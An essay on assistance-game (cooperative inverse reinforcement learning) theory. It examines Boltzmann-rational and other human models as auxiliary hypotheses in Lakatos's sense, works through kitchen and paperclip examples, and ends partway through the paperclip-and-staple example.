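# Human Rationality Assumptions as Auxiliary Hypotheses in Assistance-Game Theory

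## What is an assistance game, and what must it assume about people?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. The person's preferences determine how well both of them do, but at the start only the person knows them. The machine, which researchers call a "robot" whether or not it has a body, has to infer these preferences from what the person does while also helping. Researchers use the model to study how an AI system could be useful to someone, and safe around them, without anybody first coding that person's goals.

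Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the model its present form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). "Assistance game" is a later name for the same model. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, the "hidden-goal" decision process, but it treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, whereas CIRL treats the person as a second player who makes choices.

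Norbert Wiener described the worry behind this work in 1960, when he warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. That purpose is easy to get wrong. For example, if we reward a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

One response is to have the machine learn the purpose by watching people. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using IRL by itself. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning may correctly infer a desire for coffee but adopt that desire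 as its own, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. This is simple to fix, but the second flaw is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the robot only watches, so it leaves no room for the person to explain or the robot to ask questions.

### The game and its parts

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple, a fixed list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, A^H, A^R, P, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

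A kitchen in the morning, with one person and one robot, is enough to show what each of them does.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | what is on the counter, whether the water is hot |
| A^H | the person's actions | reach for the coffee grinder, reach for the teapot |
| A^R | the robot's actions | boil water, brew coffee, brew tea, wait |
| P | transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | water left on the heat will probably boil |
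| Θ | possible reward parameters; the person sees the true one, θ, and the robot does not | coffee or tea |
| R | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | one point when the right drink reaches the table |
| P₀ | the prior: a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, known to both players | clean kitchen, coffee and tea equally likely |
| γ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | a drink now is worth more than the same drink later |

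A random draw from P₀ sets the starting state and θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and collect the same reward. Timing varies a little between papers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) has the person act first, so the robot can respond within the same step. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and a good pair of policies has a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

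θ can be any information that determines what counts as success, so it can be more complex than a choice of drink. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task in which θ is the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Because both players share a reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by revealing it. The designer therefore doesn't have to add a bonus for asking questions or teaching. Much of the theory's appeal comes from this.

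### Where the human model comes in

The tuple has no entry for how the person chooses. Yet the robot cannot learn anything without some view on the matter. Suppose it sees the person reach for the grinder. Bayes' rule gives its new belief b′ about θ in terms of its old belief b:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · π_H(a | s, θ′)

Here π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s if their true preferences are θ. The old belief comes from the prior and earlier observations. The other factor, π_H, is the human model, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour.

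The sum in the denominator matters as much as the numerator. Reaching for the grinder is evidence of wanting coffee only because someone who wanted tea would have been less likely to do it. So the robot also needs to know what the person would have done under every other goal. This is why Lazarski and Fisac describe the change in belief as depending on the person's entire policy, not just the action the robot saw.

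There are two ways to supply π_H. A theorist can solve for the best pair of policies, then assume that the real person will play the human half. Or the designer can fix π_H in advance and compute the robot's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that this second method turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything relevant. Here the hidden part is θ. Both methods assume something about how people behave, though the assumption is less obvious in the first.

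Laidlaw and colleagues count the need for a model of the person as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games at scale. The other is the difficulty of planning under so much uncertainty. They contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of training chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers, which does not need a model that predicts how a person will respond to the assistant's actions. An assistance game needs such a model both to interpret what the person has just done and to anticipate what they will do next.

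### From the optimal person to the Boltzmann-rational person

The first and simplest human model in IRL assumed that people act optimally. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the total reward a person with preferences θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal person always takes the action with the highest Q, choosing uniformly at random among ties.

Assuming that people act optimally creates two difficulties. First, it leaves too many reward functions consistent with the evidence. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal, so no evidence can rule it out, and more plausible candidates survive too. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example in which a person keeps returning to one part of a loop of three states, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour.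 Second, if the person makes one mistake, the model gives that action zero probability under their true preferences, and Bayes' rule then permanently rules those preferences out.

The standard repair is the Boltzmann-rational person, also called noisily rational, who chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the person's choices approach those of the optimal person. In between, the person makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. With β = 1, an action one unit worse than the best is about 0.37 times as likely as the best, while an action five units worse is less than a hundredth as likely.

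Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Each option therefore has a positive desirability v, and the probability of choosing it is its v divided by the sum of v over all the options. If desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's rule becomes the Luce–Shepard rule. Applying that rule to a robot's or a person's courses of action gives the Boltzmann model, which has the same mathematical form as a distribution from statistical physics.

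Ramachandran and Amir brought the rule into IRL to handle experts who make mistakes. They used the expert's actions to update a prior over reward functions, with the likelihood of each action proportional to exp(αQ). Here α, the β above, is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Their tests used simulated experts, such as a learning program whose training stopped a little short of optimal play.

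A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached an exponential rule by a different argument. Many probability distributions over routes can reproduce the averages in the demonstrations, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns. They chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what those averages require. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. They tested the rule on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3% for the action-by-action rule of Ramachandran and Amir and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The exponential form therefore predicts routes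 fairly well, though the margin between its two versions is small, and predicting a route is a weaker achievement than recovering what the driver cares about.

The two versions are different models, though both are called Boltzmann. When three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road, Ziebart and colleagues' rule assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets one third. The action-by-action rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Papers on assistance games mostly use the action-by-action version.

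The errors in the Boltzmann model can also be read psychologically, as the result of limited effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a result by Ortega and Braun: if someone starts out indifferent between their options and has limited energy to spend finding out which are good, the Boltzmann rule is the best they can do, and β measures that energy. The 2018 paper also lists independence from irrelevant alternatives (Luce's condition on odds) among the principles that the model violates. This appears to be a mistake, since the ratio of any two probabilities in the formula depends only on the values of those two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) correctly states that the model obeys the condition.

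Obeying it also causes a problem when options are near-duplicates. If somebody likes a left-hand and a right-hand route equally, the Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the left one's probability to a quarter, though nothing about the left route has changed. Bobu and colleagues tested this with online participants choosing paths across a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. For a second group, who saw the extra right-hand routes, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Their own model, which gives similar options less weight, predicted 47.5%, and the data did not rule it out. The second group had only 37 people, so the study is good evidence of a fault with near-duplicate options but not much evidence about anything else. Some later work avoids the fault. Lazarski and Fisac,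 for instance, merge actions with equivalent effects before applying the formula.

The literature uses β in two opposite senses. In the formula above, β multiplies the value, so a high β means a near-optimal person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divide by β instead, so β = 0 means a perfectly rational person and an infinite β means a random one. Physicists would call this second quantity a temperature. From here on, β keeps the first meaning and T = 1/β is the temperature. For example, Milli and colleagues set their β to 2 in simulations, which in this notation is T = 2, or β = 0.5. A person with this value is rather unreliable and prefers an action worth one unit more by odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

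### One observed action, two conclusions

In the kitchen example, the person is equally likely to want coffee or tea. If they want coffee, reaching for the grinder is worth 1 and reaching for the teapot is worth 0. If they want tea, the values are reversed. The person reaches for the grinder.

Take β = 1. Someone who wants coffee does this with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and someone who wants tea does it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule gives

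b′(coffee) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.73

With β = 3, the first probability becomes e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 20.09/21.09, and the belief in coffee goes to about 0.95. After seeing the same action, a robot that assumed β = 0 would stay at 0.5, and one that assumed an optimal person would move to 1.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose brewing coffee gains one unit if the person wants it and loses five if they don't, because the last of the beans are wasted, while waiting gains and loses nothing. Brewing is then worthwhile if the robot's probability that the person wants coffee is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The robot that assumes β = 1 waits, while the robot that assumes β = 3 brews the coffee.

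More evidence narrows the gap, at a rate that again depends on β. If the person's choices are independent given the goal, each action of the same kind in this example multiplies the odds on coffee by e^β, so three such actions under β = 1 count as much as one under β = 3. The optimal model can break down when the evidence conflicts. If the person reaches for the grinder and then for the teapot, any Boltzmann robot in this example returns to a probability of 0.5 for coffee. The robot that assumes optimality has by then ruled out both coffee and tea, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

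Lazarski and Fisac work through a case where greater rationality stops making a person's goal easier to infer. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the only optimal move is to place a block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. A perfectly optimal person places a block at the side with probability 1 under the first goal and 1/2 under the second, so seeing that move changes the robot's prior belief b in the first shape to 2b/(1 + b). A prior of one half rises to two thirds, but a prior of one quarter rises only to two fifths, so the robot still favours the second shape even if the person wants the first. Raising β further does not help, because the move is optimal under both goals.

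β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the values. Double every Q and halve β, and all the probabilities stay as they were. In the kitchen, "β = 3 and a gap of one unit" and "β = 1 and a gap of three units" are the same model of the person.

### What the theory keeps and what it varies

Some assumptions have hardly changed across a decade of papers on assistance games. The robot aims to maximise reward for the person, by the person's own standard. It is uncertain what that standard is, and it treats what the person does as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the off-switch paper on these ideas, and the robot in that paper also learns from the person's decision to press the switch. Milli and colleagues start from almost the same assumptions (a shared reward, parameters that only the person knows, and a robot that can learn from orders) and add that the person may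 act suboptimally.

Only the fourth item keeps changing. The person may be optimal, or Boltzmann-rational with some value of β. The person may also be literal, acting only to get the task done, or pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what they will tell the robot. A literal person's choice depends on the state and on θ, while in Lazarski and Fisac's version a pedagogic person's choice also depends on what the robot currently believes. Laidlaw and colleagues build their human models partly by imitating recorded human play. Each of these models supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so a theorist can swap one for another without changing the tuple. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos would call them candidates for auxiliary hypotheses around a hard core.

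Other parts of the set-up also vary, though less often. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the common reward and the private preference but lets the preference change from round to round, whereas the 2016 definition holds θ fixed. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, so the person's behaviour is no longer its only evidence.

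The human model also can't be arbitrary. The off-switch paper assumes that the person acts, "at least probabilistically", in line with a utility function, and some such link must hold for behaviour to count as evidence of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's decision about the switch is random and unrelated to how good the robot's plan is, the robot never does better by asking first than by taking the better of its other two options, going ahead or switching itself off.

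## When is a changed assumption progress, and when is it a patch?

Suppose the kitchen robot brews coffee for someone who wanted something else. A theorist can't tell from this mistake alone which assumption to change. The robot's β may have been too high, so it read too much into one reach for the grinder. Its prior may have been wrong, or Θ may have contained only coffee and tea when the person wanted water. Or the basic idea may be mistaken, and a robot shouldn't try to infer what people want from what they do.

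### Why a failed prediction does not locate the error

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described this problem for physics in the early 1900s. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, a physicist has to combine it with many others, including theories about how the instruments work. With C for the central theory, A for these auxiliary hypotheses and O for the predicted observation, the reasoning goes:

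If C and A are both true, then O. But O is false. So C and A are not both true.

We can't learn more than this from logic alone. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect a patient the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch to examine each wheel. The doctor has to guess where the illness is from its effects on the whole body.

One of Duhem's examples was the speed of light in water. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and François Arago concluded that the projectile theory was false. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted only Newton's system as a whole, which included assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a new system around projectiles that agreed with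 Foucault's result.

Duhem did not think that every such rescue was reasonable. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) explains that Duhem left the decision to scientists' "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory that light consists of projectiles by repeatedly adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses, and gave up after Foucault's experiment. Logic didn't compel him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. This view is plausible, but it gives an outsider little help in judging whether a rescue is reasonable.

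### Hard core, protective belt and two kinds of progress

Imre Lakatos wanted something closer to a rule. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he proposed judging a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. The theories in a research programme share a hard core, which researchers agree not to blame when a prediction fails. They may instead adjust or replace the auxiliary hypotheses that form a protective belt around the core. A good programme also has a positive heuristic, Lakatos's term for a rough plan for improving the belt.

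Changing the belt is therefore a normal part of good science, and each change should be judged by what it adds. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version has more empirical content than the old one, meaning it rules out more and so predicts something the old version did not. It is empirically progressive if observations confirm some of that extra content. Lakatos called a change degenerating if it fails this test, for instance by only redefining a word so that the counterexample no longer counts.

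Lakatos allowed changed assumptions time to succeed. In a story he used in lectures, a planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. Telescopes find nothing, so the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the small planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the Newtonian blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Each step adds a testable claim. Lakatos required only that observation confirm such claims "intermittently", which was meant to give scientists a lot of room to keep defending a theory after failures.

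In assistance games, the natural candidates for the core are the ideas that have hardly changed since 2016, such as the robot's uncertainty about the reward. The human models belong to the belt. The assistance-game papers do not use these terms, so this division is an outsider's interpretation, based on what researchers have kept and what they have changed.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently kept the laws and changed the auxiliary hypothesis about how many planets there are. They calculated the position and mass an unseen planet would need to pull Uranus off its calculated path. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted (*The History of Astrometry*,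 2012).

Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts slightly more each century than the theory predicts. Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), he suggested in a letter published in September 1859 that a planet inside Mercury's orbit could be the cause, and he named it Vulcan. That December an amateur astronomer, Lescarbault, wrote to him about a possible planet crossing the face of the Sun. Le Verrier inspected the instruments and took the report seriously, although *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) notes that he admitted the object was too light to explain the shift. He still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877, but the planet does not exist.

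The explanation came from a change to the core, when Einstein proposed general relativity in 1915 to replace Newton's theory. General relativity implied a shift of 42.89 arcseconds a century, which Gillies compares with Simon Newcomb's 1898 figure of 41.24, plus or minus 2.09. It also predicted how far starlight would bend near the Sun, and expeditions during the 1919 eclipse supported the prediction. This fits the pattern that Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes as usual when a central theory is replaced. The old theory can reach the right answer only if someone adjusts its auxiliary hypotheses for that purpose, while its rival needs no such adjustment and also correctly predicts something else.

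Le Verrier twice protected Newton's laws by proposing a new planet, first Neptune and then Vulcan, and each time he made a definite prediction that astronomers could check. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) notes that Karl Popper described even Neptune as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. By Lakatos's test, both changes were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was also empirically progressive. Neither Le Verrier's motives nor the form of the hypothesis could have shown in advance which proposal would succeed. So we shouldn't object to a new human model because its author introduced it to save an earlier result. To judge the model, we need to know what else it implied and whether anyone tested those implications.

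Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, distinguished three faults that people tend to call "ad hoc". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) lists them. A revised theory may predict nothing that its predecessor didn't. It may make new predictions that nobody has confirmed, as with the proposed planet Vulcan. Or the revision may not fit the programme's own way of developing. A well-known example of a poorly fitting revision is the defence of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. When some materials turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

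### What counts as a new prediction?

For a change to count as progress, Lakatos first required it to predict a "hitherto unexpected" fact. Martin Carrier points out in *On Novel Facts* that this is very strict, because the fact must be both unknown and improbable given what people already accept. Oddly, Einstein's theory would get no credit by this standard for explaining the extra shift in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had already known about the shift for over half a century.

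Zahar proposed instead that a known fact can count as new if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Alan Musgrave counted a prediction as new if the best rival theory does not also make it. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls novelty by date temporal, Zahar's version heuristic and Musgrave's theoretical, and treats them as the three main accounts. Mercury's shift was known before Einstein's theory, but it counts as new for that theory by both Zahar's and Musgrave's standards. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, warn that scholars still disagree about this and several other famous cases.

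The same split can arise over a human model. Suppose psychologists recorded two sets of choices ten years ago. In one, the better option was worth one unit more than the worse, and people chose the worse one 27% of the time. In the other, the gap was two units, and they chose the worse one 12% of the time. Today a theorist who has seen only the one-unit data sets β to 1, because that gives an error rate of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, for the two-unit choices.

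If novelty depends on when a result became known, both results are old and the model has predicted nothing. The 12% error rate does count as new under the use standard, because the theorist did not need it to set β. It is also new on Musgrave's account if the main rival is a model in which people make mistakes at a fixed rate, since that model would predict 27% again. The 27% does not test the Boltzmann model, because the theorist could have set β to match any error rate between zero and one half.

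Worrall makes this point about adjustable numbers precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an example from optics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. An experiment that determines the wavelength supports the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to believe that light is a wave. In the same way, the 27% supports β = 1 for someone who already accepts the Boltzmann formula, but gives no reason to accept the formula.

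Deborah Mayo and Jarrett Leplin object to judging evidence by how a theorist used it. Mayo points out that a claim about a class's average test score could hardly be better supported than by calculating it from the list of scores, even though the claim is then built from the data. Worrall's account can accommodate this example because nobody doubts that the class has an average, whereas the form of the human model is in doubt. Leplin objects that a theorist's knowledge and intentions don't affect how well a theory stands up. Worrall answers by asking whether anyone would need the evidence to build the theory, whatever its author had in mind.

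There is a practical reason to care about novelty, although some philosophers have denied that it matters at all, and John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were mainly good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". Data contain noise, and someone who tunes a model to one set of data may fit the noise, and the model will then do badly on the next set. This is why machine-learning researchers keep some data back for testing, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi trips. The held-back trips are new by use, but only modestly so, since they come from the same city and the same sort of driving. Douglas and Magnus note that it is harder to find out what a theorist used than when a fact became known, but readers of a published human model can at least check which data were used to set its parameters.

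### A theory that is partly mathematics and partly advice

Lakatos developed his test mainly for sciences such as astronomy and optics. Assistance-game theory also contains theorems and advice for people who design machines. Its papers report four kinds of result, and each kind can be shown wrong in a different way.

| Kind of result | A kitchen example | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
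| Formal consequence | A robot that assumes β = 3 should brew coffee after one reach for the grinder | A mistake in the derivation |
| Simulation result | With simulated people, a robot that estimates β wastes fewer beans than one that assumes β = 3 | A bug, or a failure to get the same result again |
| Claim about how real people behave | People reach for the wrong thing less often when the mistake costs them more | Observing people |
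| Claim about how an assistant performs with real people | People get the drink they want more often from a robot that estimates β | Trying both robots with people |

People's behaviour can confirm or refute only the last two kinds. Even if nobody were Boltzmann-rational, every correct theorem about Boltzmann-rational people would still hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result about a person who decides at random is one such theorem. A simulation can give unexpected results, and is often the only way to find out what a complicated model implies. But a programmer wrote the simulated person to follow the human model, so the result can't be evidence that real people follow it. Bobu and colleagues' experiment could test the Boltzmann model because real people chose the paths, and their choices departed from the model's prediction.

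Formal results still need some standard of progress, and Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics offers one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his main example, Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The number of corners minus edges plus faces is supposed to be 2. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

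One way to save Euler's formula is to restrict it to solids without holes or tunnels. This excludes too much, because a cube with a square tunnel cut straight through it still obeys the formula (16 vertices − 24 edges + 10 faces = 2). If we keep adding restrictions like this, we end up with the empty claim that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds. A better repair would find a relationship that covers all solids, including the exceptions to the original formula.

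A theorem about robots can lose content in the same way. Suppose a theorist proves that a robot will behave well with an optimal person, learns that the robot fails with people who make mistakes, and restricts the theorem to people whose mistakes do no harm. The new theorem may be correct, but it has less content than the old one. A theorem that gives the robot's behaviour as a function of how unreliable the person is would have more content.

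Lakatos also had a test for whether formal work is drifting from its original problem. Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence can partially confirm scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. He didn't object to researchers solving a different problem from the one they started with, as long as it was at least as interesting. In extreme cases, though, they solve only problems they created themselves. The original problem in assistance-game theory is how a machine can help someone whose preferences it doesn't know, so a new theorem should bear on that problem, and not just on a difficulty that the previous human model introduced.

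Design advice needs evidence of the fourth kind. "Have the robot estimate β" is good advice if assistants built that way serve people better than the alternatives do, whether or not the human model is accurate. A crude model might produce a good assistant, and a more accurate one might be so hard to compute with that the assistant gets worse. A changed assumption can therefore be progress in psychology without being progress in engineering, or the reverse.

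### Three objections

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, argued that if scientists and funders use the test to decide which programmes to abandon, they will sometimes abandon one that was about to recover. If they don't use it for such decisions, he argued, the test has no practical effect.

The first half of this argument has some historical support. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at 35.5, seemed to refute him, and Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. Ernest Rutherford's school explained such cases only after 1910, by showing that a supposedly pure element could be a mixture that chemical methods can't separate. Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, also made a judgment that later looked awkward. He argued in 1974 that the attempt to explain group differences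 in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the attempt to explain them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain.

Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that people may keep working on a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Feyerabend's dilemma as still unsolved, which seems right if Lakatos's reply is meant to support an account of scientific rationality. But the reply is good enough for a narrower purpose, because a reader can learn something by checking what a change of human model has predicted so far, without telling anyone to stop work.

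In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan argued that science progresses by solving problems, and that a solution counts whether or not it came with a surprising prediction. He also counted conceptual problems, such as inconsistencies within a theory. This standard seems fair to assistance games. The robot that assumes an optimal person breaks down when it sees the person reach for the grinder and then the teapot, and the Boltzmann model removes that breakdown. That is worth something even though nobody predicted anything new. But a count of solved problems is easy to inflate, as the Carnap case suggests, and it depends on somebody's judgement of which problems are important. It makes sense to record both what difficulty a change removed and what checkable predictions it made.

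A modeller might object that the optimal person is an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless plane, and shouldn't be treated as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Lakatos would have agreed with much of this. He used the word "model" for a set of assumptions that researchers know they will replace, and more or less know how. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed Sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size, and eventually let them pull on one another. He made the early changes for theoretical reasons, without being forced to by observations. The step from the optimal to the Boltzmann-rational person may be a planned refinement of this kind.

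The defence has limits. Newton knew roughly which simplification he would drop next, so anyone who uses the defence for a human model should be able to say what will replace the model and why. Also, unlike Newton's point-like planets, the idealised person in an assistance game can become part of the model a robot uses to choose its actions. In the kitchen example, the robot that assumes β = 3 brews the coffee, while the one that assumes β = 1 waits. A designer whose machine acts on an idealisation needs to know how large the resulting mistakes will be with real people.

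### Two precedents: economics and Bayesian psychology

Economists have argued about rationality in Lakatos's terms since the 1970s. Lakatos's student Spiro Latsis, who later edited *Method and Appraisal in Economics* (1976), applied those terms to the standard theory of the firm. He placed rationality in the theory's hard core, as the assumption that decision-makers know the relevant facts about their situation and choose the best option open to them. He judged the programme to be degenerating. In *General Equilibrium Analysis* (1985), E. Roy Weintraub defended general equilibrium theory. He argued that the proofs that a market equilibrium exists were work on building the core itself, so critics should judge them as mathematics and look for empirical progress in the applied work around them. Other economists came to doubt Lakatos's method, partly because they could not agree on what belonged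 in the core.

Assistance games move rationality from the core to the belt, where its degree can be revised. When rationality is in the core, a theorist has to explain a bad choice by something else, such as poor information or unusual tastes, and can nearly always find a taste that makes the choice a good one. In assistance games, the theorist can instead say that the person made a mistake. This is more realistic, but it means that when somebody who seemed to want coffee reaches for the teapot, the theorist can revise either the preference or the degree of rationality.

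Bayesian psychology is a closer parallel because it explains judgements with the same rule the robot uses to update its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised work that explains behaviour as optimal inference while ignoring how the mind carries it out. They argued that modellers have too much freedom in choosing their assumptions if they don't have to account for mental processes. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis similarly argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modellers often choose priors, likelihoods and costs after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well.

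A modeller can fit the same judgement with different pairs of prior and β. Suppose that people who watch someone reach for the grinder judge the odds of coffee to be 2.7 to 1. An even prior and β = 1 give these odds. A prior probability of 0.27 for coffee and β = 2 give the same result, since prior odds of 0.37 multiplied by e² also come to 2.7. Infinitely many other pairs fit too, so a good fit to this one judgement is very weak evidence for any particular pair.

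In *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* (2011), Nick Chater and colleagues replied to Jones and Love that hardly anyone holds the view under attack. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012), answered Bowers and Davis by separating the Bayesian framework from the particular models that researchers build with it. Data can count against a model, while a framework is judged by whether it is more useful than other frameworks. This is close to Lakatos's view of a hard core, and it is a reasonable defence of the framework. But it means that only the models can be tested, and only if the modeller gives up some freedom beforehand. In the coffee example, the modeller could ask people how likely coffee is before they see the reach, and estimate β from a separate task. With both numbers fixed, the model would give definite odds, which people's judgements could contradict.

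## What follows if people teach the robot?

The optimal person and the Boltzmann-rational person both act as they would if no robot were watching, though the Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes. Real people sometimes choose an action because of what the robot might learn from it. Someone who just wants a cup of coffee has no reason to open the cupboard where the spare beans are, but someone showing a robot how to make coffee might well open it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A robot that expects only efficient behaviour would conclude that the teacher wanted something from the cupboard.

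### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the usual assumption in IRL "demonstration by expert". The expert takes whatever action earns the most immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot's beliefs. To see whether a person should behave this way, they defined a simplified assistance game with two phases. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns acting, and the robot learns about θ. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

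The deployment phase is easy to analyse because the robot gets no more evidence about θ and must act on its current belief. Their second theorem shows that its best policy is to act as if θ were equal to the average of that belief. For example, a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3 should act as if θ = 1/6. So if the person demonstrates as an expert, the robot's best response is to run IRL during the learning phase and maximise reward for the average θ afterwards.

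Their third theorem concerns the person's best response to that robot. Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. The theorem states that there are games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E

In these games, when a robot responds perfectly to an expert, the person has a reason to stop behaving like one. A single example is enough to prove the theorem, which does not establish how common such games are.

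### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Before it sees what the person does, it considers all values of θ equally likely.

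An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

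Now suppose that θ = 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. The person's three choices lead to these totals:

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

The expert chooses two staples, which are worth 1.02 immediately, over one of each, which is worth 1. But the robot then wrongly infers that the person strongly prefers staples. By choosing one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 immediately but gains 4.1 from what the robot does next.

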